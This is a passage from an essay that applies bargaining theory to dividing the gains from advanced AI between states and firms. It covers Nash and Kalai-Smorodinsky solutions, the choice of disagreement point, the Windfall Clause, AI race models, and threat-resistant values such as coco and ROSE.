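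Kıbrıs points out that the sum does not depend on the disagreement point, so the rule can leave a party worse off than with no deal unless the theorist rules out such outcomes separately. The rule is also not monotonic. In the shared system, the outcome with the largest total moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), so P loses from the upgrade, as it does under Nash's solution.

| Rule | Units to L | Units to P | L's utility | P's utility |
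|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the money | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky; egalitarian on this scale | 61.8 | 38.2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Utilitarian on this scale | 75 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

All four bargaining rules give P less than half of the money, and their results differ more if the project grows. The next table shows how many units P gets when the total rises from 100 to 200 and then to 400, while L still values money linearly and P still values it by its square root.

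| Rule | Total of 100 | Total of 200 | Total of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 38.2 | 100 | 243.8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38.2 | 76.4 | 152.8 |
| Nash | 33.3 | 66.7 | 133.3 |
| Utilitarian | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Under the utilitarian solution, P gets none of the growth, because every unit after the twenty-fifth adds more to L's utility than to P's. Under the egalitarian solution, P eventually gets more than half, because it takes more and more money to raise P's utility as fast as L's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions keep the percentages constant. If the gains from AI are very large, the choice between the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions will matter far more than the choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky.

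### The easily satisfied party

Suppose P's utility is its share of the project raised to the power 0.1. P then gets 63% as much utility from one unit as from all 100, and it would accept a tenth of a unit for certain instead of a 50% chance of getting the whole project. P gets 16.5 units under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, 9.1 under Nash's and 7.7 under the utilitarian solution.

These small shares have some merit. If P really is content with 9.1 units, which give it 79% of the utility it could get from the project, giving it more would make L much worse off and P only slightly better off.

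But the curve doesn't show why P values the first unit so highly. P could be a state with few wants, or one that urgently needs electricity for its hospitals.

How long the benefits last matters too. A state with little use for money now can save or invest it, and its wants may grow, so low current demand is a weak reason to give it a small share of profits for decades. Low demand is a better reason for a small share when the parties are dividing influence over one decision of a shared AI system. If a small change to the system fully meets P's concern, P has no obvious complaint about L deciding the rest.

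Parties also have an incentive to hide modest wants. Kıbrıs explains that under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party can get more by acting less risk-averse than it is. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that under Nash's solution, each party does best to report the least curved utility function it can, whatever the other reports. If both do this when dividing a single good, they split it equally. An arbitrator who relied on L's and P's own reports might therefore divide the gains 50–50. P would get a small share only if it were honest or the arbitrator could measure its preferences independently.

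### Where a common scale could come from

Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky need no interpersonal comparison, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions cannot do without one. Economists have suggested several sources for it.

Willingness to pay is one way to compare gains between parties. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, imagines two people who want the same indivisible item. One values it at $100 and the other at $50. If these sums have absolute meaning, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, but a scale-invariant rule could not take the difference into account. Among states, however, willingness to pay also reflects wealth. A rich state might offer more for a minor convenience than a poor one could offer for a vaccine programme, and maximising the total gain in money would then favour the rich state.

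Another approach sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, and treats these ranges as equally important. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that the answer depends on which outcomes the range includes. They retell an example about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, and the fifth dies of an illness that the other option would cure. If each child's range covers only these two options, the option with the extra toys wins by four to one. If it covers everything that could happen to each child, including a fatal illness, one extra toy hardly counts and the cure wins.

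The same choice arises for L and P. If the range covers only the project, all 100 units are worth 1 to each state. If it runs from the worst future a state could face to the best, the whole project might be worth 0.01 to L and 0.1 to P, because P has more urgent uses for the money. The utilitarian solution would then give P all 100 units, while the egalitarian solution would give L 99 of them, since P needs only one unit to match L's gain from 99.

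So the judgement that money does more good in P supports a larger share for P if the aim is the largest total, but a smaller share if the aim is equal gains. People who want to share AI's benefits with poorer countries and describe their aim as equality may mean equal final welfare, which neither rule provides.

Physical measures such as years of healthy life or errors in prediction avoid some of these problems because anyone can check their units, but they don't settle which comparison is fair. In the North Dakota example, both groups were measured in the same units but had very different amounts to gain. Han and colleagues find that requiring equal absolute improvements would use up nearly all the possible improvement for white workers and serve non-white workers poorly.

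### Three or more parties

Nash's solution and its axioms extend easily to any number of parties, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not. In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), Roth proved that with three or more parties no rule can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic, even in the weak sense that Demuynck's proof uses. The theorem applies to rules that must work for every problem with a closed, bounded and convex payoff set in which some agreement benefits everyone.

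Suppose a third state, C, joins L and P, and the three can choose either of two designs for a shared system or a lottery between them. The first design gives utilities of 0 to L, 1 to P and 1 to C. The second gives 1 to L, 0 to P and 1 to C. Every efficient outcome therefore gives C 1. Now suppose the options expand to include every combination in which no state gets more than 1 and the three utilities add up to at most 2. This set is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each state 2/3. C's utility falls from 1 to 2/3, even though each state's maximum is still 1 and every earlier option remains available.

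In the smaller problem, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the no-deal outcome, because the three fractions are equal only when they are all zero. If the states can throw utility away, the rule gives each of them 0.5. C could have had 1 without leaving the others worse off, so half of its possible gain is wasted.

In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) repaired the rule by adding steps. The new version first maximizes the smallest fraction, then the second smallest, and so on. In the example, L and P get 0.5 each and C gets 1. Driesen describes this version as efficient for every problem in its domain, which covers any number of parties but assumes that they can discard utility. Imai also keeps symmetry and scale invariance, and adds a limited form of independence of irrelevant alternatives that applies only when the ideal point stays the same.

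The repair weakens monotonicity. Imai's axiom guarantees that a party does not lose when the possibilities grow only if the combinations available to the other parties stay the same. In the example, L and P could at first have no more than 1 between them and later could have 1 each, so the axiom does not protect C, which still falls to 2/3.

With free disposal, the egalitarian solution raises all three states from 0.5 to 2/3, but the original waste remains. Samet and Kalai (1985) extended the egalitarian approach to problems in which subgroups can also cooperate, in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*. They found that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic. An agreement among many states would therefore have to allow some waste or accept that progress can make a member worse off. Most negotiators would probably prefer to avoid the waste and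 compensate the losers, but they can only do this if the parties have something they can transfer.

### Choices that the parties cannot split

The theorems about two parties assume a convex payoff set, which lotteries guarantee, but some decisions about AI may not allow lotteries. Suppose L and P will build one data centre, and whichever state hosts it gets 1 while the other gets 0.4. If they cannot use a lottery but can discard utility, the usual extension of Nash's solution treats both sites as equally good. The corresponding version of Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each state 0.4, even though the host could get 1 without reducing the other's payoff. If they can toss a coin to choose the site, both solutions select the coin toss, which gives each state an expected payoff of 0.7.

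Peitler regards this as irrational. Under the standard theory of choice, a coin toss is worth the average of its two results, so nobody can strictly prefer it to both of them. Peitler's axiom of *no benefit of randomization* therefore requires that any outcome that is among the best without lotteries remain among the best when lotteries are allowed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both violate this axiom, because allowing the coin toss means they no longer select outcomes they selected without it.

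Peitler's alternative is the *relative utilitarian solution*, which adds up the fraction each party gets of its best possible gain and maximises that sum. Nash's solution maximises the product of the same fractions, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes them equal when there are two parties. Peitler's rule rests on efficiency, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, Imai's limited form of independence, and a requirement that a lottery between two equally good outcomes be as good as either. For L and P, it gives L 75 units, as the utilitarian solution does. But if the project doubled in size, P's amount would double to 50 instead of staying at 25, because the rule measures each state's gain against its new maximum.

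Peitler supports the axiom with a case in which two people want one indivisible item, and the device that tosses a coin for it has some probability of destroying it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions select the coin toss whenever that probability is below 1, so they give both people equal chances even when the item will almost certainly be destroyed. Some people value equal chances as a matter of fairness. Peitler replies that they may really value a public procedure or protection against a biased arbitrator, and asks whether a secret coin toss by an unbiased arbitrator would still seem worth the risk of destroying the item.

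The cost argument is persuasive against very expensive lotteries, but it does much less to justify the relative utilitarian solution as a way to divide AI's gains. If two parties value money linearly, every efficient split has the same sum of fractions, so the rule permits any of them, from an even split to one party taking everything. A slight change in the available payoffs can then determine the outcome. Steinerberger considers a payoff set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, *ε*), where *ε* is a tiny positive number. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions stay close to (0.5, 0.5), while the relative utilitarian solution is (1, *ε*), which gives almost everything to the first party. Steinerberger compares this party to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require them.

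Steinerberger also measures how far apart the rules' solutions can be in any two-party problem, after scaling both maximum gains to 1. The relative utilitarian solution can lie up to 0.707 from either Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky are at most about 0.372 apart, which happens when the payoff set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). Nash's solution is then (0.5, 1), and Kalai-Smorodinsky's is (0.67, 0.67). In Steinerberger's view, Nash perhaps gives too much weight to the second party's advantage here, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives it none.

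A small distance in utility can mean a large difference in money. For the easily satisfied P, the two solutions are only 0.09 apart on this measure, but P gets 16.5 units under one and 9.1 under the other.

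## What each party gets if there is no deal

In the examples so far, L and P got nothing without a deal. Suppose instead that L could build a smaller version of the project without P's component and earn 40 units. L's utility at the disagreement point is then 0.4, while P's is still zero. The payoff set is unchanged, but three of the four rules now give L much more.

| Rule | Units to L if neither state has a fallback | Units to L if it can secure 40 alone |
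|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 61.8 | 82.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 77.1 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 80 |
| Utilitarian | 75 | 75 |

Under Nash's solution, L gets its 40 units plus two thirds of the other 60. The egalitarian solution changes the most, because it equalises gains and L's disagreement point is now higher. The utilitarian solution doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point.

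A fallback is worth even more to P. If P could secure 16 units without a deal (a utility of 0.4) and L could secure none, P's share under Nash's solution would rise from 33.3 units to 52.7. That increase of 19.4 units is larger than the fallback. A poor state could therefore gain more from a modest AI industry's effect on its bargaining position than from the industry's output.

### Candidates for the baseline

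Someone applying these rules to AI has to choose a no-deal outcome as the baseline. The table gives Nash's solution for seven possible baselines, using invented utilities to show how much the solution depends on the baseline.

| No-deal outcome | L's utility | P's utility | Units to L | Units to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world before transformative AI | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| L develops AI alone, P unaffected | 0.4 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
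| L develops AI alone, P loses exports | 0.4 | −0.2 | 85.1 | 14.9 |
| A race for all 100 units, which L has a 60% chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 72.7 | 27.3 |
| The same race with a 50% chance of disaster | 0.3 | 0.2 | 69.3 | 30.7 |
| Sabotage | −0.1 | −0.5 | 78.7 | 21.3 |
| An equal claim, worth 30 units to each state | 0.3 | 0.55 | 51.1 | 48.9 |

L's share varies by 34 units across these baselines. Switching between the four rules in the original example changes it by only 13.

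The simplest baseline is the world before transformative AI. Governments already have figures for income and health in that world, and the baseline fits what people usually mean by the gains from AI. It also protects P if AI would otherwise make P poorer, because returning P to where it started doesn't count as a gain. But nobody can choose to return to that world. If L will build advanced AI with or without P, the alternative to a deal is a world with L's AI.

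Separate development is closer to what would happen, and it lets L keep the value of what it can do without help. But if the deal goes ahead, nobody will ever observe L's solo project, so L has a reason to exaggerate its value. L can also change its fallback. *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) criticises treating a negotiator's best alternative as a last resort unrelated to the other side. When the sole supplier of an essential component and a customer whose highly profitable product relies on it need each other, refusing an offer may only mean that the talks continue. Sebenius quotes the merger lawyer Martin Lipton, who estimated that bringing in another party at the start is worth about 50%, compared with 1 or 2% for negotiating better at the end. In the example, a second source for P's component that raised L's fallback from nothing to 40 units would be worth 13 units to L, even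 if L never used it.

Separate development may also harm P, for instance by automating work that P used to export. If this lowers P's utility by 0.2, L's share in a deal rises from 80 units to 85.1, so L gains from harm it would do if there were no deal.

If both states are trying to build the same technology, a race may be the most realistic baseline. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) uses each side's chance of winning as its fallback. In one example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them. Each group has an even chance of controlling the first artificial general intelligence and values that control at 100, so the race is worth 50 to each. A compromise that removes the suffering ecologists least mind losing might be worth 60 to each. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, Nash's solution under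 Tomasik's figures gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from racing.

The risk of an accident makes the race worth less to both sides, so they gain more from a deal. Without that risk, L and P would both accept any split that gives L between 60 and 84 units. If the race has a 50% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, the range widens to between 30 and 96. L's advantage also shrinks, because a good chance of winning is worth less when the prize may be destroyed. But L and P may disagree about how likely a disaster is, and the one that thinks it less likely will hold out for more.

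Conflict is another baseline, since powerful states can damage each other's data centres, supply chains and networks. In the table, sabotage lowers L's utility by 0.1 and P's by 0.5. L's share rises from 66.7 units to 78.7, although L has produced nothing and would also lose from the sabotage. This baseline also gives each side a reason to create threats that it would otherwise have no use for.

An equal claim treats AI as partly a common resource. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that generative AI unlocks value in training data that people produced over centuries. *The Windfall Clause* adds that humanity at large will have borne the risk of AI development. Suppose L and P each have a right to half of some common resource, such as data. Each would get 30 units by using its half separately, and they would get 100 in total by pooling their halves. Nash's solution is then close to an even split.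 The utilitarian solution would leave P with 25 units, less than the 30 it would get without a deal.

When the parties are dividing influence over an AI system, an equal claim corresponds to each party having an equal chance of deciding everything. The main objection to both versions is that a party with a moral claim to half of something may not be able to get half without a deal. Both versions also need an argument for treating the whole resource as common, including the chips and engineering that L paid for.

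An arbitrator can measure fair gains from a baseline other than what the parties would really get without a deal, but a party will refuse a deal that gives it less than its real fallback. L gets 51.1 units under the equal-claim baseline, so it gains from the deal if its real fallback is 40 units but will refuse if its real fallback is a race worth 60.

### Boundaries around what each party can walk away to

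Most bargaining solutions assume that the no-deal outcome stays fixed while the parties talk. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that it often doesn't. If someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, the other side may call the police instead of going home, so the payoff without a deal depends on how the parties behave during the talks. Nash discussed this problem in 1953. Critch thinks a fallback is well defined only if something protects it.

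Critch proposes to find the disagreement point by looking for boundaries. Living systems, from cells to states, maintain boundaries such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Critch suggests asking three questions. Is there already a physical boundary strong enough for each party to retreat behind? If not, does a social convention protect one? If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which positions they would occupy? If any answer is yes, each party's fallback is to withdraw behind its boundary and use its own resources.

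For L and P, this would rule out sabotage and support separate development as the baseline. L could run its own project in its own data centres, and P could keep its component. This is attractive because it lets parties refuse a deal safely without first settling a full theory of justice.

It is less clear which harms cross a boundary. A cyberattack on P's power grid plainly does. Cheap AI services that put P's call centres out of business enter through ordinary trade, and a boundary that kept them out would also keep out most of the benefits. An accident in L's data centre might begin entirely inside L's territory and then spread beyond it. Critch thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends largely on whether such boundaries hold.

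Parties also often fight over the boundaries themselves. Critch notes that war between states is mostly about violating borders or drawing new ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, suggests that a failed negotiation may lead to a second, and perhaps a third, with each party retreating to a tighter and less comfortable boundary each time. L and P would then have a series of possible disagreement points, and the stronger state might do better at each later one.

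### Whether bargaining power should count

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite raised the moral problem in a 1954 lecture, published the following year. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and want to play in the same hour each evening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their utilities as follows.

| | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
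|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite took the disagreement point to be Luke and Matthew both playing at once. This is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who likes silence even less. Matthew therefore has a *threat advantage*, meaning he can press for better terms because he has less to lose if the talks fail.

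If Luke and Matthew divide the evenings between them, Nash's solution lets Luke play on one evening in 14, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives him four in 11. Braithwaite's own rule, which sets the two men's gains in a fixed proportion, gave Luke roughly two in five. If Braithwaite had used silence as the disagreement point, Nash's solution would have given Luke about 31% instead of 7%. The men's preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what happens if they fail to agree.

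John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that threat advantage is no basis for justice. Matthew may win the argument because he can stand the noise better than Luke, but that doesn't entitle him to more evenings. Rawls instead asks what people would agree to if they did not know their own position. The distribution of advantage would then look to them like the result of a lottery, as Binmore (2007) describes it. Someone who might turn out to be either L or P would have little reason to accept terms that reward L for being able to hurt P, and would probably also question whether L's lead in AI should count, since it owes a good deal to history and luck.

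David Gauthier wanted to keep morality founded on bargaining between self-interested people, but with a starting point that excludes anything a party gained by making others worse off. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) calls this condition the *proviso* and derives it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people who take something for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes the reason for it: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Gauthier rejects James Buchanan's earlier proposal to start from what people would get by acting without cooperation, and John Harsanyi's to start from the threat point.

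The proviso would remove the 12 units that L gains from being able to sabotage P, but it would let L keep the advantage of its solo project. P's lost exports are harder to judge. The proviso seems to allow them if L's project would have been just as profitable without taking P's customers, since L then did not gain through P's loss, but it may not if the profit comes from taking those customers.

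Gauthier argues that it is rational for a self-interested party to accept the proviso if it expects to benefit from cooperating with the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarian theories, contractarians think an agreement can secure cooperation only if its starting point was fair, because people who signed under duress will look for a way out. This gives L a good reason to restrain itself if it needs P's cooperation for decades, but a weak one if it needs the component only once. Lehning also notes that in Gauthier's theory rights are the basis of the agreement, so bargaining cannot justify them.

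Tomasik doubts that any such restraint will hold against real power. Compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", he writes, and although this offends common ideas of fairness, "there seems no way around it." People can still care about the weak, but their concern then counts in the bargain as one of the things the powerful want. The division also depends on what each party can offer. In another of his examples, one faction wants staples and a rival with twice its power wants paperclips. The staple faction discovers a design that can hold paperclips inside its staples. It can now demand more than a third of the resources in return for using the design, although its chance of winning a fight hasn't changed.

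Tomasik's power-based baselines are more convincing forecasts than Gauthier's, at least for states with no court above them. But they do not answer Rawls's objection, because predicting an outcome accurately does not make it just.

### Before and after the winner is known

The no-deal outcome also changes as a race goes on. Suppose two rivals, F and G, race for 100 units, all of which go to the winner. F has a 60% chance of winning and G has 40%. Each one's utility is the square root of its share, so racing gives F an expected utility of 0.6 and G 0.4. F would accept as little as 36 units for certain, since √0.36 = 0.6, and G would accept 16. Before the race, both prefer any split that gives F between 36 and 84 units to racing. Nash's solution gives F about 61.

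Once F or G has won, it has all 100 units and will accept none of these splits. The gain from the early deal came from insuring each party against losing, which the winner no longer needs.

The room for agreement shrinks gradually. If F's chance of winning rises to 90% partway through the race, F will accept no less than 81 units, and Nash's solution gives it about 92. G therefore does best to settle early if it expects to fall behind, while a party that expects to grow stronger has reason to wait. Tomasik compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and notes that Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

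An early deal also requires the rivals' estimates of their chances of winning to be roughly compatible. Suppose F believes it has an 80% chance and G believes its own chance is 65%. F will want at least 64 units and G at least 42, which is more than the 100 available. A party with increasing returns to resources may refuse even when the estimates agree. If 100 units are worth four times as much to it as 50, it would rather take an even chance of getting all 100 than a guaranteed 50.

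Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied how such timing affects the choice of a rule. Suppose F and G will share an AI system whose entire output will be worth 1 to one of them and 0.5 to the other, with equal chances either way. They can apply a rule after they learn which party values the output more, or before, when they can agree on a plan for both cases.

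1. Under the egalitarian solution applied afterwards, the party that the system suits gets a third of the output and the other gets two thirds. Each then has a utility of 1/3.
2. If they apply the same rule beforehand, they agree that whichever party the system suits will get everything. Each has an even chance of 1, or an expected utility of 0.5.
3. The utilitarian solution gives everything to the party that the system suits, whether they apply it before or after.

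Myerson proved that an efficient rule must be utilitarian if its results do not depend on when the parties settle. He also proved that an efficient rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian if it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and never makes a party expect less from settling early than from waiting. Nash's solution is efficient and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so one party can sometimes do better by delaying the agreement, even if both are honest about their chances.

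The example also shows a drawback of settling early. When the uncertainty ends, one party has 1 and the other has nothing, and the loser may well call that unfair. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (2004) proves that several reasonable assumptions rule out judging a distribution purely by people's prospects beforehand or purely by the results. On that view, F and G's equal chances at the start would count in favour of the outcome but would not fully excuse leaving one of them with nothing.

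### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI firms pledge a share of any extreme profits before any of them has a serious prospect of earning them. The rate would rise in brackets, like an income tax, as a firm's profits grow relative to gross world product. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%.

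Under the proposal, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion that year, roughly a tenth of its profits. In 2019 the firm might have had, optimistically, a 1% chance of reaching that position. By the proposal's estimate, the expected cost of signing is about $650 million in present value, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The firm's directors could reasonably approve that sum as a gesture of good faith, but they would find it much harder to approve $488 billion.

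American company law seems to allow the commitment, because courts judge such decisions by what directors knew at the time. The proposal compares the commitment to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That sum would have been an absurd salary for a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

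One objection is that governments should tax the windfall instead. According to the proposal, taxes might be better overall, but persuading a few firms is easier than winning a political majority, and a clause could send money across borders. The proposal does not specify who should receive the money. The firms agree among themselves to give up part of a future windfall, and the people who would benefit take no part in the negotiation.

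Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found another reason for firms to sign. They added the clause to Stuart Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model of an AI race. In the model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest firm wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the other firms each get something between 0 and 1. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

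In the main example, two firms have capabilities between 0 and 2, and losing safely is worth 0.5. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to twice its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader only slightly ahead therefore takes large risks. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58.

Suppose both firms pledge the whole windfall to good causes. The winner and the loser get the same value from the donations, so neither gains by cutting safety to win, and the race becomes completely safe. Each firm is better off signing if it values the donated windfall at more than 58% of what it would get from winning and keeping the money. With five firms, the model's chance of disaster without a clause rises to 45%, and the threshold for signing falls to 33%. Firms therefore have the most reason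 to sign when the race is most dangerous. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that none could hold back while others committed.

Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would have no incentive to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Their equations support this only when the lead is small. Suppose both firms in the main example have pledged everything and value donated money at 60% of money they keep. The leader gets 0.6 if the clause stands. If the clause collapses, the leader's expected payoff equals the safety level it would choose, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead is more than 0.3. Given the range of capabilities in the model, the lead is that large about 72% of the time. A smaller pledge could persuade some of these leaders to stay. But a leader that is 0.5 or more ahead would choose full safety anyway, so it has no selfish reason to accept any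 clause.

The model is therefore a good argument for signing early, but a much weaker one for expecting the winner to keep its word voluntarily. *The Windfall Clause* warns that firms may escape their obligations through loopholes, accounting or plain refusal, and says that monitoring and enforcement need careful design.

### When the deal itself shifts power

Enforcement matters even more if the agreement makes one side stronger. Suppose F and G agree to stop racing. G closes its programme, leaving F as the only developer, and F promises G 39 units once the technology works. If F pays, G's utility is 0.625. If F doesn't pay, G gets nothing and can't return to the race, which was worth 0.4 to G. G should therefore sign only if it thinks F is at least 64% likely to pay.

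A larger promise helps only up to 64 units, because giving up more would leave F worse off than racing. Even at 64 units, G needs at least a 50% chance of receiving them. If G trusts F less than that, the two will race even though both would prefer a deal that F was certain to honour. International relations scholars call this a *commitment problem*, and it can prevent agreement even between fully rational parties who agree about all the facts.

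Two firms can ask a court to enforce the contract, although Bova and colleagues note that a firm with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings. States have no comparable court. G could instead ask to share control of the project, or close its programme in stages as F pays, so that it never has to trust F with much at once. It could also demand payment in advance, but F does not yet have the 100 units, and the things it could hand over now, such as chips or model weights, are also what G would need to restart the race.

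## Threats, and rules meant not to reward them

The no-deal outcomes considered so far were fixed before the talks began. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to parties who choose them. Each party first declares a *threat*, meaning what it will do if the talks fail, without knowing the other's threat. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply Nash's original solution from there.

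A party therefore chooses its threat for the effect on the final division, even if carrying out the threat would hurt that party, as sabotage would hurt L in the earlier example. Any threat that improves one party's terms worsens the other's, so the first stage is purely competitive, and Nash showed that it leads to only one pair of final payoffs. The model assumes that the parties are bound to carry out their threats. Otherwise P could ignore L's threat, since L would have no reason to sabotage anything once the talks had failed.

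### The coco value

The calculation is simpler when the parties can pay each other and value money linearly. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, divide any two-party game into a cooperative part, in which both parties want the largest total, and a competitive part, in which each wants to finish as far ahead of the other as it can. If *s* is the largest total and *d* is the lead that the first party gets in the competitive part when both play it as well as possible, the *coco value* (for "cooperative-competitive") is:

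first party: *s*/2 + *d*/2

second party: *s*/2 − *d*/2

In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers a day and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
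| Vendor 1 at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and make $400 between them. The largest total is $680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. In the competitive part, both choose the beach and vendor 1 finishes $200 ahead. The coco value gives each vendor half of the largest total, $340, then adds half of that lead, $100, to vendor 1's share and subtracts it from vendor 2's, which leaves them with $440 and $240. To reach this division, vendor 1 pays vendor 2 $160 a day to work at the airport.

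*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) showed that the main earlier theories of bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, all give this answer when two parties can make side payments. Anyone who rejects the result must therefore reject something these theories share.

### The reward for building weapons

Suppose L and P both value money linearly and have a joint project worth 100 units. Without a deal, L would earn 20 units and P nothing, so L's lead is 20 and the coco value gives L 60 units and P 40. L then builds a weapon that could destroy 40 units of P's existing assets at no cost to L. This raises L's lead to 60, and the coco value now gives L 80 units and P 20. L gains 20 units, half the harm it could do, without using the weapon. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, makes the same point in *Less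 Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*: if someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a harm, the ability to inflict it is worth $500 under the coco value.

P has the same incentive. The next table assumes that either state can build such a weapon for 5 units, and subtracts that cost. L's payoff comes first.

| | P has no weapon | P has a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| L has no weapon | 60, 40 | 40, 55 |
| L has a weapon | 75, 20 | 55, 35 |

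Each state does better by building the weapon, whatever the other does. If both build it, they divide the project as they would have without weapons, but each is 5 units poorer. A breakdown in the talks would also be much more destructive.

The incentive is weaker if using the weapon also harms the party that uses it. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, extend the coco value to any number of parties and apply it to "spoilers", such as an official who can withhold a permit. If the output of a very large number of people depends on one official's approval, the official's position is worth about 25% of that output. If withholding approval without good reason carries an expected penalty of half the lost output, the position is worth only about 6%. Penalties for carrying out a threat can therefore reduce the reward for being able to make it, even if no threat is ever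 carried out. A treaty against attacks on data centres might work this way, if the attacker expected to be penalised.

Kalai and Kalai derive their value from five axioms. Diffractor traces the problem to one of them, which says that gaining another option should never leave a party worse off. Kalai and Kalai think an arbitrator should at least not punish parties for revealing what they can do. The axiom is reasonable when the new option is a better technology, but less so when it is a weapon.

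Diffractor also doubts that having more options should always help. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent will swerve. If that car had a steering wheel, its driver would have to swerve some of the time.

One way to discourage threats is to count only fallbacks that each party would want to carry out, given what the other is doing. The parties would then equally split what they gain over such a fallback. Diffractor proposed a version of this but noted that a game can have many such fallbacks, with no clear way to choose between them.

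### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. It imagines that one party has the *initiative*, which means that it commits to a move first and the other then responds in its own interest. The parties' payoffs are averages over the two possible orders. For L and P without weapons, the steps are:

1. L has the initiative and proposes to keep all 100 units. P would get nothing by refusing, so a token payment is enough to persuade it. L gets 100 and P gets 0.
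2. P has the initiative. L could earn 20 units by refusing, so P has to leave it 20. P gets 80.
3. Averaging the two cases gives L 60 units and P 40.

In general, the party with the initiative picks a move and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that produces the largest total. It can extract that total minus the most the other could have earned by responding selfishly, so it picks the move that maximizes this amount. The other party then proposes the best joint plan overall, guarantees the first party what it could have extracted, and keeps the rest. The formula looks like the coco value, except that *d* is the difference between what the two parties can extract.

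L's weapon no longer helps it, and the division stays at 60–40. If L has the initiative, firing lowers the largest total from 100 to 60 and P's best selfish payoff from 0 to −40. Both fall by 40, so L can still extract exactly 100. If P has the initiative, L gains nothing by firing, so P doesn't need to give L anything to prevent it.

The ROSE value can also reduce bargaining power that doesn't come from weapons. It gives hot-dog vendor 1 $560 and vendor 2 $120, while the coco value gives them $440 and $240. Vendor 2 would earn only $20 more at the beach than at the airport, but its presence there costs vendor 1 $300. The coco value rewards vendor 2 for that cost, while the ROSE value mostly reflects the $20. But vendor 2 is an ordinary competitor who would really go to the beach, and may reasonably ask why it should get so little of the $280 that cooperation adds.

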